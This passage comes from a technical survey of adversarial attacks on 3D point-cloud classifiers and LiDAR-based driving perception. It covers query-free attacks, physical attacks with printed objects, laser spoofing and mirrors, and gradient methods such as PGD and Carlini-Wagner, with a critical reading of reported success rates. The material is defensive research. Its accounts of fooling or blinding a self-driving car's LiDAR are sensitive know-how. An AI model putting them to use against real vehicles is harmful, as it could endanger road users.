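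How well an attack transfers also depends on the victim model. CoSA fooled PointNet on 35.5% to 39.7% of objects and PointMamba on 62.7% to 74.3%, depending on which of the other three models served as the surrogate. An average over all surrogate-victim pairs would hide this difference.

### Attacks with no queries and no surrogate classifier

Some attacks, sometimes called "no-box", use neither the victim classifier nor a surrogate, so the attacker can compute only properties of the data. Naderi and Bajić describe an early "model-free" example that combines fourteen features of a point cloud to choose which points to drop. They list it under black-box.

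Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *NoPain*, look for places where the data itself is ambiguous. They use an autoencoder to turn each of the N objects in a dataset into a feature vector yᵢ. They then match random noise to these vectors by optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. A noise vector x goes to the object with the largest value of

⟨yᵢ, x⟩ + hᵢ

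where ⟨yᵢ, x⟩ is the dot product and hᵢ is an offset for that object. The method adjusts the offsets until every object receives an equal share of the noise. This divides the noise into N regions, one per object.

Two almost identical noise vectors on either side of a border may map to very different objects. The attack finds such borders by checking whether the angle between the objects' feature vectors exceeds a threshold. It then decodes a weighted average of the two vectors into a point cloud that mixes characteristics of both objects. The attack doesn't search against a classifier, so it takes only 0.026 seconds per cloud.

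On ModelNet40, *NoPain*'s point clouds fooled PointNet on 100% of objects, DGCNN on 88.7%, PCT on 85.7% and PointConv on 82.8%. Five older attacks that used PointNet++ as a surrogate fooled PointNet on 13.0% to 54.5% of objects, though one of them, the shape-invariant attack, did better on PCT, at 91.3%. *NoPain* was less successful on ShapeNetPart, a set of objects in 16 categories, where its rates ranged from 53.3% to 75.0%.

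There are two reasons to read these rates with caution. First, every attacked cloud has passed through an autoencoder, so a classifier may mislabel a cloud merely because the decoder rebuilt it badly. Decoding the original features without mixing them would test for this, but the ablation tests vary only the number of neighbours and the angle threshold. Second, a wrong label is less clearly a mistake when the cloud is a deliberate mixture of two objects, although the Chamfer distances to the originals are similar to those of several older attacks.

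Even a "no-box" attacker knows something about the victims, because the autoencoder was trained on the same dataset. Vassilev and colleagues call access to data with the same distribution as the training data a typical grey-box assumption, and most surrogates in transfer attacks rely on it too. An attacker who sends random changes to the victim and reads its scores needs no such data. The attack with the least access to the victim may therefore need the most information about its training data, which makes knowledge hard to put on a single scale.

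### Why the number of queries matters

The four cases differ in what the attacker needs:

| Case | Victim's answers | Queries per object | Other requirements | Success on ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-invariant attack | Scores | 30 to 417 on average | Surrogate classifier | 95.8% to 100% |
| 3DHacker | Labels | Over 10,000 | Objects of other classes | 100% |
| CoSA, from PointNet | None | 0 | Surrogate classifier, autoencoder | 48.8% to 62.7% |
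| NoPain | None | 0 | Autoencoder | 82.8% to 100% |

The victims and distances differ, so the last column doesn't rank the attacks, but it does show that a success rate can mislead on its own. An attack with a 100% success rate is of little use to someone who can query the victim only 50 times if it needs more queries than that. The operator of an online model can charge for queries, limit them or watch for thousands of nearly identical inputs. Vassilev and colleagues say the primary challenge for black-box attacks is reducing the number of queries, and that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

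Query counts can also show that a defence hinders an attack more than the success rate suggests. When Huang and colleagues added the outlier filter to PointNet, their black-box attack's success rate fell only from 99.9% to 89.7%, but the average number of queries rose about 21-fold, from 29.9 to 638.9. The filter might therefore work well against an attacker limited to 100 queries.

Query counts also need context. Huang and colleagues could reduce theirs sharply by moving each point further, but this made the change more visible. An average may also cover all attempts or only the successful ones, and failed attempts tend to use the most queries because they run until the attacker gives up. The most useful figure would be the success rate at several fixed query limits, with the same perturbation budget.

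### Are white-box tests realistic?

Tao and colleagues object to white-box attacks on the grounds that most real 3D applications don't share details of their models. Huang and colleagues add that even people who test a model's robustness often can't see these details, because they are trade secrets. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because they use only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

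This objection also applies to some black-box attacks. The shape-invariant attack needs the victim model's scores, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping those scores secret could protect a self-driving car. Actual attackers may use neither kind of method. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The samples included 100 adversarial examples, whose makers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images instead of optimisation.

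The main argument for white-box tests is that they address the worst case. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything that a less informed attacker can, so the best white-box attack is at least as successful as the best black-box attack with the same budget. Keeping the parameters secret is also weak protection, since they can leak and, as Li and colleagues point out, some attacks extract them from a deployed model.

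However, the bound holds only for the best white-box attack, and the particular attacks researchers test may be weaker. A high success rate proves that the model has harmful inputs within the budget, but a low rate may only mean that the attack failed to find them. The outlier filter on PointNet would seem effective if tested only with the attack of Xiang and colleagues, which succeeded on 12.0% of objects, but the white-box version of the shape-invariant attack succeeded on 97.4%.

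A manufacturer looking for weaknesses in its own model has the parameters and little reason not to use them. To estimate the threat from outsiders, it also needs black-box tests with realistic limits on queries and data, because white-box results are a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer to another model. An attack that fooled PointNet every time fooled DGCNN on 1.4% of objects.

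## Where does the attacker touch the system: the data, the object or the sensor?

Most attack tables label the interface, where the attacker's change enters the system, as either "digital" or "physical". These labels cover at least four cases. The attacker may edit the numbers that go into the model, edit the point cloud before software converts it into those numbers, design an object and test it only in simulation, or test an object or a laser signal on a real sensor. The differences matter because an attack can lose much of its effect between the object and the model.

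### From the object to the model

A LiDAR sends out pulses of laser light in known directions and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time Δt, the distance to the object is

d = c · Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the return journey. An echo after 200 nanoseconds, for example, puts the object 30 metres away. Direction and distance together give one point, and the sensor also records the strength of the echo. If no echo returns, there is no point. As Kim and Kaur (2024) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, the system then assumes that nothing is there.

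*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes the remaining stages in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The software uses a map to discard points outside the area of interest. It then divides the area into a grid and replaces the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as the point count and the greatest height. The neural network receives this grid instead of the points and estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an object. Finally, the software groups cells into objects, draws boxes around them and tracks them over time. A group counts as an object only if its average confidence is above 0.1 and it contains more than three points.

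Other systems prepare the cloud differently. According to Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of 19 physical attacks on LiDAR, many models summarise the points in 3D cells or flatten them into a view from above, because a sensor can produce millions of points per second. An attacker can intervene at any of these stages:

| Stage | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Object or scene | The shape of an object |
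| Path of the light | Where the sensor's own pulses go, using a mirror |
| Laser return | The echoes the sensor receives, using another laser |
| Point cloud | The coordinates in the data |
| Prepared input | The values in the grid or image that the model receives |

A classifier tested on ModelNet40 has almost none of these stages before it. The point cloud comes from a computer model and goes almost directly into the network, so the label "digital" is clear enough. For a LiDAR system, the same label could refer to either of the last two rows of the table.

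### Editing the cloud or the model's input

Many networks that segment LiDAR scans take a range image, a flat picture in which each column is a horizontal direction, each row is one of the sensor's channels and each pixel holds a distance. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) compared two attacks on such a network in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*. Perturbing the 3D point cloud before the software converted it into a range image lowered mean overlap from 0.527 to 0.444, a fall of 15.9%. Changing the pixels of the range image directly lowered it to 0.365, a fall of 30.9%.

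They attribute the difference to rounding and distortion in the conversion. Their range images for one dataset have 1,800 columns, so if the columns cover a full circle, each is 0.2 degrees wide, or about 7 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. A point that moves 3 centimetres sideways will often stay in the same column, and its distance from the sensor hardly changes, so the pixel keeps nearly the same value. A move of 3 centimetres towards the sensor does change the pixel. The conversion therefore removes much of a perturbation spread over all three directions. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a limit on how far points move in space isn't equivalent to a limit on how much pixels change.

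An attacker's changes can also be lost when points are sorted into a grid. Some detectors record only whether each cell is filled or empty, so moving a point within its cell has no effect on them. An attacker who skips a stage avoids the losses at that stage. In the attack on the vision-language model PointLLM, changing the features directly succeeded about three times as often as shifting the points.

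To change a range image, an attacker would need access to the software running in the car, and could probably use that access to alter the output as well. A test of this attack is therefore better evidence about the network's weaknesses than about a likely threat. But an attack closer to the model can produce more realistic data. Changing a pixel moves a point along its laser beam, to a place where the sensor could have measured it, whereas an attack that shifts points freely can put them where no beam passes.

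### Printing the altered shape

To turn an altered point cloud into a solid object, the attacker has to build a surface through the points. A scanner then measures new points on that surface, and few of them coincide with the ones the attacker chose. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, measured the effect of each step. They altered 20 objects from each of six ModelNet40 classes to fool PointNet++, with a penalty to keep points close to their neighbours. They then rebuilt the surfaces in software and sampled new points in two ways. Averaged over the six classes, the success rates against a version of the network that takes 1,024 points were:

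| Points given to the classifier | Any wrong class | Randomly chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| The altered cloud itself | 99.9% | 71.7% |
| Points on the new surface closest to the altered cloud | 95.3% | 60.8% |
| Random points on the new surface | 50.2% | 6.8% |

Rebuilding the surface weakened the attack only slightly, since points close to the altered ones still fooled the network. Random sampling caused most of the drop in the attack's success. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the attack relies on crowding points into vulnerable regions, and that uniform sampling spreads them out again. The effect also varied widely by object. With random points, the untargeted attack still succeeded on 92.5% of bottles but only 18.1% of cars. Random sampling is the more realistic of the two tests, because a scanner has no access to the attacker's original points.

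Tsai and colleagues also printed ten objects and scanned them, and seven fooled the network. The attack failed mostly on complex shapes, for which the scanner lost many points, and on hollow ones such as bowls and cups, whose insides it could not capture fully. With only ten objects, the success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%.

In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022), Miao, Dong and colleagues alter the mesh from the start, so they don't have to rebuild the surface. Their attack, ε-ISO, keeps the curvature of the surface close to the original. They first ran a "pseudo physical" test, in which software samples points from the altered mesh without anyone printing the object. The targeted attack succeeded on 98.45% of objects against PointNet and 99.58% against PointNet++. In the same test, the method of Tsai and colleagues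 reached only 6.24% against PointNet++, close to the 6.8% in the table above.

Miao and colleagues then made the task harder by rotating the objects, which reduced success against PointNet to 82.50% for a version optimised against the worst rotations and 76.20% for one optimised against random rotations. When they printed and scanned 50 objects from each version, the rates were 80.12% and 72.36%, so printing and scanning lowered success by only a few percentage points once the attack allowed for rotation. The gap between the two printed versions corresponds to about four objects out of 50, so the two decimal places overstate its precision. The rates presumably average several samples or scans per object, because 80.12% of 50 is not a whole number.

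Both teams used a 3D scanner that produces a mesh of the whole object. A LiDAR on a car captures only the side facing it, often from far away and with few points, so an attack that works with a scanner may not work on the road.

### Objects designed for LiDAR

An object meant to fool a LiDAR has to work through the sensor's fixed beams. Each point must lie where a beam meets a surface, so the attacker can't move points independently. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) describes the task as a search for a mesh M that makes a detector f fail on the cloud

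G(P, M, t)

where P is the original scene, t is the mesh's position and G computes which beams hit it. The mesh must also be physically possible. That condition is difficult to check directly, so researchers replace it with simpler ones, such as a limit on size and a penalty for rough surfaces.

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed a single mesh to work on the roof of every car. They added it by simulation to recorded street scenes from KITTI, where it hid the car beneath it in 80% of cases at an IoU threshold of 0.7. A random object on the roof reduced detection only slightly, which shows that the mesh's specific shape mattered.

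"Physically realizable" in the title means that someone could build the object. Tu and colleagues simulated it by computing the points its mesh would return and adding them to the recorded scan. They did not remove points behind the mesh, although a real object would block the beams that reach them. The attack's success also depends on the detector. It hid 77.3% of cars when they designed and tested the mesh on PIXOR, which uses a top-down view of the scene, but the transfer rate between PIXOR and another detector, PointPillar, was only 8.2%.

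Cao and colleagues had designed adversarial objects for LiDAR a year earlier, in an attack called LiDAR-Adv. They scanned a real road, took the beam directions from that scan and computed where the beams would hit their object. Unlike Tu and colleagues, they removed the background points that the object would hide. They could then search for a shape that Apollo missed or mislabelled when the simulated object was placed in the real surroundings.

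Apollo's preparation stage made Cao and colleagues' search somewhat less effective. Apollo counts the points in each grid cell, and small movements leave the count unchanged, so the search has no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced the counts with smooth approximations. An object that fooled this substitute could still fail to fool the real software because the two produced slightly different grids, so they refined the approximation to match Apollo's grid more closely.

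In the original paper on this attack, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed their objects and tested them with cars carrying LiDAR. They report that an object could consistently mislead the system in a moving car. Li and colleagues write in their survey that the attack was evaluated only in simulation, an error that may have arisen because the search ran in simulation. They also describe the rooftop attack as simulated only, which fits the experiments on KITTI.

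*Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review, reports that LiDAR-Adv's hidden object went undetected 71% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. If a table printed this success rate next to "physical", readers could assume that it came from the road tests, which the label doesn't establish even if it is correct.

### False laser returns

An attacker can aim a laser at the sensor instead of placing an object near the road. This attack, called LiDAR spoofing, can inject false points or remove real ones.

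An early example has a confusingly similar name to LiDAR-Adv and shares two of its inventors. Adv-LiDAR, by Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tries to make Apollo detect a vehicle directly ahead that doesn't exist. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives its success rate as about 75% and describes the search, which in slightly simplified notation is

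minimise L(x ⊕ Φ(T)) subject to T ∈ A

T is a set of false points, and A contains the sets that a spoofing laser could produce. Φ is Apollo's preparation stage, x is the grid from the real scan, and ⊕ merges x with the grid made from the false points. L is lower when Apollo is more confident that the false vehicle exists. The attack succeeds if this confidence passes Apollo's normal threshold.

In Adv-LiDAR, the set A limits the attacker to points that a laser could create, but those points are merged computationally in the grid, and success depends on the model's confidence. Li and colleagues class this as an attack on real sensors, which reasonably describes where the change is meant to enter. However, the 75% success rate comes from the computed merging, not from aiming a laser at a moving car.

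Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, did test spoofing on a moving vehicle. Their target was localisation, in which a vehicle works out its own position by matching each scan to earlier scans or a map. The three algorithms they attacked match shapes geometrically and contain no trained classifier, so this falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial attack. It is still useful here because the same study compares simulated and real interference with the sensor. The average position errors, in metres, were:

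| Algorithm | Simulation, removal | Simulation, injection | Vehicle, removal | Vehicle, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.8 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| A-LOAM | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| hdl_localization | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The simulated figures are for the most vulnerable places on the route and for removal that leaves random noise behind. They vary widely between runs, and the error was calculated differently in the vehicle tests, so removal and injection are best compared within each setting. Injection caused larger errors than removal for two of the three algorithms in simulation, but removal caused larger errors for all three on the vehicle. Nagata and colleagues think the order changed because their equipment could inject only part of the false wall assumed in the simulation. A simulation can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order as well as exaggerate their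 effect.

Removal caused errors above 4.2 metres in all three algorithms, but injection errors stayed below 4.2 metres for two of them, so the study's abstract is right only about removal when it reports errors above that figure for all three. All the errors would still be serious, since Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.29 metres is enough to reach the lane line on a local road. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the vehicle relied on LiDAR alone and the researchers limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, which left the algorithms fewer surroundings to match.

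The attack worked best in open places with few distinct shapes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for cities and interiors, where the older kind of injection often fails. An attack counted as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. In simulation, with false points added to recorded scans, the new version succeeded in 87.2% of trials and the older one in 22.8%. Two of the three algorithms tested also used motion sensors, so adding one is not enough by itself to stop the attack.

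In indoor tests with a real laser and a real LiDAR, the attack's success rate was close to 100% for all three algorithms. The researchers recorded scans during an attack and ran each algorithm on each recording 100 times with different random starting values. The rate therefore shows that the algorithms fail reliably on those recordings, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a new attack would succeed in another building. The attacker also needs to know the sensor's scan pattern, and the attack may not work on newer LiDARs with protection against interference. In simulation, a defence that compares the LiDAR's position estimate with motion-sensor data detected the attacks with a precision of 96% and a recall of 97%, so few alarms were false and few attacks went unnoticed.

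These experiments don't settle whether spoofing works in ordinary traffic. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks at high speed and long distance, which the researchers consider a gap in earlier work, since it had succeeded mainly in controlled environments. Their system follows a moving vehicle. They also developed a removal attack meant to work on newer LiDARs that mark their pulses to recognise their own echoes. If it works, protection that stops an attacker from adding false points may still let them remove real ones.

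### Mirrors

An attacker can use a mirror to redirect the sensor's own pulses, without a separate laser or any change to the shape of the detected object. The sensor calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so it places a reflected object behind the mirror, where there may be only empty road. A mirror can also send pulses away from a real obstacle, so that the obstacle leaves no points in the sensor's data.

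In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The detector labelled a reflection as a car with 65% to 74% confidence, depending on the set-up. In other trials, a traffic cone disappeared from the point cloud, and the software marked its position as free space. When Autoware was driving the car at 8 km/h, it stopped for the false obstacle.

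The crashes that Yahia and colleagues report happened only in simulation. They fitted formulas to their measurements of real reflections and used the formulas to add false points to a simulated car's scans. In all three configurations they list, the car braked sharply and another vehicle hit it from behind. The evidence that mirrors can deceive the detector and stop the car is physical, but the evidence for a collision also depends on the simulated speeds and the behaviour of the vehicle behind. They didn't test whether the self-driving car would hit the hidden cone.

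### What the interface field should record

The attacks on objects and sensors have very different kinds of evidence behind them:

| Attack | Where the change enters | Computed or simulated result | Result with a real sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Object | 50.2% with random points | 7 of 10 printed objects |
| ε-ISO | Object | 82.50% with rotation | 80.12% with printed objects |
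| LiDAR-Adv | Object | Rendered objects fool Apollo | Printed objects mislead a moving car's system |
| Rooftop mesh | Object | 80% of cars hidden | None |
| Adv-LiDAR | Laser return | About 75% | A few hundred false points injected |
| SLAMSpoof | Laser return | Injection usually stronger | Removal stronger, errors up to 8.4 m |
| D-SLAMSpoof | Laser return | 87.2% | Nearly 100% of repeated runs |
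| Mirrors | Path of the light | Collisions | False car, hidden cone, emergency stop |

The entry for Adv-LiDAR's real sensor comes from SLAMSpoof's account of early spoofing work. It concerns the ability to create points, not the ability to make Apollo detect a vehicle.

A table could handle these cases with one field for the stage where the attacker's change enters and another for the equipment or software that produced the input when the success rate was measured. The rooftop mesh would have the entries "object" and "renderer", and ε-ISO's 80.12% would have "object" and "3D scanner". An attack tested both in simulation and on a real sensor would need two rows.

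The second field does not rank the evidence from worse to better, because simulated and physical tests have different weaknesses. Simulation let Tu and colleagues use the 6,544 cars in their KITTI validation set, far more than anyone could fit with a printed object, without risking a real collision. But their 80% result is only as reliable as the program that computed the laser returns. Tsai and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by printing their objects, but they had only ten, so the statistical uncertainty is large.

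## How do gradient methods find the change?

A gradient shows how the victim model's output changes when a point moves slightly. Attack tables often list "gradient" as the method for two different searches. One looks for the input on which the model does worst, within a budget that caps the size of the perturbation. The other looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong output.

### What the gradient measures

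A classifier's loss measures how far its output is from the correct answer. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and moves the points to raise it.

Let J(x, y) be the loss for a cloud x whose correct class is y. The gradient ∇J contains three numbers for each point, the rates at which the loss changes as the point moves along the three axes. Suppose these are (0.3, −0.4, 0) for one point. Moving the point along the first axis raises the loss, moving it along the second lowers it, and moving it along the third has no effect. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, is the rate of increase in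 that direction. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute these numbers for all points with a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

In PointNet, many of these numbers are zero because only critical points affect the output. A gradient attack therefore moves only the critical points at first, although other points may become critical as the cloud changes.

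### Two problems under one name

With D as the distance metric and ε as the budget, the fixed-budget problem is

maximise J(x′, y) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

and the minimum-distance problem, here in its targeted form, is

minimise D(x, x′) subject to F(x′) = t′

Either can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack with a fixed budget, the attacker minimises J(x′, t′), the loss for the target class.

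An attack with a fixed budget can fail, and its success rate measures how often it works within that budget. If there is no limit, the attack can nearly always succeed by changing the point cloud more, so the distance is more informative than the success rate.

Naderi and Bajić call fixed-budget attacks "gradient-based" and minimum-distance attacks "optimization-based", and write that the latter use the model's logits instead of its gradients. These names are misleading because both kinds of attack are optimisation problems, and attackers normally solve both with gradients. The logits are only the numbers some attacks use to calculate their loss.

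### Raising the loss within a budget

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for images, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive number with 1 and each negative number with −1, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, adapted the method to point clouds and considered two alternatives to the sign function. One divides each point's gradient by its own length, so all points with a nonzero gradient move equally far. The other divides each point's gradient by the length of the whole cloud's gradient, so more sensitive points move further.

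For a point with gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0) and a step of 0.01, the sign rule moves the point by (0.01, −0.01, 0), a distance of 0.0141. Dividing by the point's own gradient length, 0.5, moves it by (0.006, −0.008, 0), a distance of 0.01. The whole-cloud rule divides by the combined gradient length of all the points. If the only other point has gradient (0, 0, 1.2), the combined length is 1.3, and the two points move by 0.0038 and 0.0092.

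The sign rule suits images better than point clouds. If none of a point's three rates is zero, the rule can move it in only eight directions, the diagonals of the coordinate system. Rotating the object changes these directions relative to its surface. Liu and colleagues found little difference between the rules' success rates in early tests with repeated steps, but they left the sign rule out of their main comparison because it restricts movement so much.

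They tested the other two rules in untargeted attacks on ModelNet40 objects that the model had classified correctly:

| Rule | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cloud, one step | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Whole cloud, ten steps | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Each point, one step | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Each point, ten steps | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Whole cloud, ten steps, capped movement | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| Whole cloud, ten steps, kept on the surface | 26.0% | 24.5% |

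Repeating the step helps because the gradient describes the loss only near the current cloud, and each repetition recalculates it. On a subset of 16 clearly different classes, ten steps with the whole-cloud rule also ended closer to the original than one step did, at an average L2 distance of 0.6 against 1.0. In the same test, a single step that moved every point with a nonzero gradient by 0.05 produced an average L2 distance of 1.2. Moving all 1,024 points would have produced 1.6, so only a little over half of them had a nonzero gradient.

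Points that move far from the surface become visible outliers. *PWAVEP* (2026), which presents a defence, describes this as the main weakness of the early methods taken over from images. Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. They capped each point's movement at the average distance between neighbouring points, or they kept points on the surface by removing the part of the movement that leaves it. If v is the movement and n the surface normal, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface, the remaining part is

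v − (v · n)n

If the normal is (0, 1, 0), the sign rule's movement of (0.01, −0.01, 0) becomes (0.01, 0, 0), so the point slides along the surface. Liu and colleagues also stopped each point at the edge of the triangle it came from, so the object keeps its shape and only the spacing of the points changes.

This still fooled PointNet on 26.0% of objects in the full set, but on only 4.3% in the 16-class subset. Many of the errors on the full set were therefore probably confusions between similar classes, such as chairs and stools.

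### Projected gradient descent

Repeated steps can add up to more than the budget allows. Projected gradient descent corrects this after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π replaces a cloud outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. The loop is:

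1. Start from the original cloud or from a random cloud within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move the points by one small step.
3. If the cloud now exceeds the budget, apply Π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

For example, if no coordinate may change by more than 0.02, three steps of 0.01 in the same direction bring the change to 0.03, and Π reduces it to 0.02. If the budget limits the L2 distance of the whole cloud, Π shrinks all movements by the same factor. In some versions, each step also follows the direction of earlier ones (momentum), which helps the search leave a poor local maximum.

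The loop may still end at a local maximum and miss a worse input elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues examined this risk by starting the search from 100,000 random positions around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close, so the researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find much worse inputs. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, so it may not hold for point clouds. *Topo-ADV* reports its success without restarts and with two random restarts, which are meant to bring the search closer to the worst case within its budget.

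### Minimising the distance

The condition F(x′) = t′ is hard to use in a gradient search because most small changes leave the label the same. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds. Their attack on image classifiers then solves

minimise D(x, x′) + c · f(x′)

They compared seven functions and found this one the most effective, with Zₖ again the logit of class k:

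f(x′) = max(0, max over k ≠ t′ of Zₖ(x′) − Zₜ′(x′))

If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5, f is 3, and its gradient gives a direction that narrows the gap. Once the target has the highest logit, f is zero and only the distance term remains, so the next steps move the input back towards the original until the target loses its lead. The search therefore settles close to the decision boundary. Some versions require the target to lead by a margin κ, which keeps the result further from the boundary.

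The result also depends on the weight c. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases the distance was within 30%. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works.

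Xiang and colleagues brought this method to point clouds but put the weight on the distance:

minimise f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

A large λ does the same as a small c, which is easy to overlook when comparing settings between papers. Their loop is:

1. Choose a value of λ.
2. Minimise the expression by gradient descent and record the successful cloud closest to the original.
3. Raise λ if the attack succeeded, to make the change smaller. Lower λ if it failed.
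4. After ten rounds, return the closest successful cloud from all of them.

This procedure takes far more computation than a fixed-budget attack. One recent attack that follows it uses ten rounds of 500 steps, or 5,000 gradients per object, while Liu and colleagues' repeated attacks used ten gradients per object.

### Four attacks on PointNet

Xiang and colleagues used this loop to shift points and to add scattered points, clusters and miniature objects. All the attacks were targeted and used the 2,250 object-target pairs described earlier.

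Shifting points succeeded on every pair of classes, with an average L2 distance of 0.30 for objects scaled to a unit ball. The average was 0.09 for the easiest pair and 0.47 for the hardest. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, which is consistent with most of PointNet's gradient falling on critical points.

Adding points is harder to set up because a new point could go anywhere. Xiang and colleagues solved this with "initialize-and-shift", which places the new points exactly on top of existing ones, preferably critical points, and then lets the gradient move them. A duplicate leaves PointNet's maxima unchanged, so the attack starts from the original output. At the end, they discard the new points that have barely moved.

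This attack also succeeded on every pair. With the Hausdorff distance, it added 88 points on average, all within 0.18 of the surface. With the Chamfer distance, it added only 51, but some were as far as 0.42 away, because the Chamfer distance is an average, and a few distant points raise it only slightly if the others stay close.

For clusters, which start from the target class's critical points, the distance term keeps each cluster compact and close to the object. The fourth attack starts instead with a model airplane at 30% of its original size, made of 64 points, and penalises changes to its shape. Xiang and colleagues chose an airplane to imitate small drones hovering around an object. Success rose steeply with the number of added shapes:

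| Shapes added | Clusters, all pairs | Clusters, hardest pair of classes | Airplanes, all pairs | Airplanes, hardest pair of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64.0% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 80.0% | 97.3% | 56.0% |

The abstract reports a success rate above 99% "for all targeted attacks", but only three of the eight settings reached it, namely shifted points, scattered points and three clusters. A single cluster also had to be large to work. It averaged 0.54 across at its widest, more than a quarter of the unit ball's diameter, compared with 0.18 for each of three clusters.

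Clouds made this way are closely fitted to one network's parameters. When Xiang and colleagues trained a second PointNet from different starting values, the shifted clouds fooled it only 5.5% of the time, even counting any wrong class as a success, compared with 48.3% for clouds with three added clusters. One likely reason for the low rate is that minimising the distance leaves a cloud just past the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary lies elsewhere.

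### Dropping points

A point is either in the cloud or not, so deleting one has no gradient, and there are too many possible sets of 100 points out of 1,024 to test them all. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) instead move points towards the centre of the cloud. A point at the centre carries almost no information about the shape, so moving it there should have nearly the same effect as deleting it. They checked this on thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 points in one cloud and moving them to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs.

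Let r be a point's distance from the centre, which they define by the median of each coordinate. The point's saliency score is

s = −(∂J/∂r) · r²

The score has a minus sign because moving a point inwards reduces r. The factor r² comes from a rescaling that Zheng and colleagues chose, and other powers are possible. Suppose a point is at (0.6, 0.8, 0) relative to the centre, so that r = 1, and its gradient is again (0.3, −0.4, 0). The loss changes by 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.14 per unit of outward movement. The score is therefore 0.14, and since it is positive, deleting the point should raise the loss.

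The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recomputes the scores and continues until it has used up its allowance. It recomputes them because a point may become important only after its neighbours have gone. The printed pseudocode has the attack delete the points with the lowest scores, which contradicts the text and the results. With 200 of 1,024 points deleted, the accuracy of PointNet on ModelNet40 was:

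| Points deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 87.7% |
| Critical points that supply the most maxima | 58.1% |
| Highest saliency scores | 44.3% |

The saliency attack has a fixed budget, which is the number of points it deletes. It lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ to 58.5% and of DGCNN to 64.2%.

The deleted points tend to form whole parts, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues note that people also see some of the remaining point clouds as other objects, so some of the model's new labels are not clearly wrong.

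### Building a defence into the objective

Because gradient attacks tend to create outliers, removing outliers is an obvious defence. Liu and colleagues' filter deletes any point whose average distance to its ten nearest neighbours is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the cloud. On their 16 classes, the filter deleted many of the points that the ten-step whole-cloud attack on PointNet relied on, and cut the attack's success from 74.2% to 16.2%.

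An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the search. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense*, did this with an attack called JGBA. SOR stands for statistical outlier removal. In Naderi and Bajić's notation, slightly adapted, the attack solves

maximise J(x′, y) + λ · J(S(x′), y) subject to an L2 distance of at most ε

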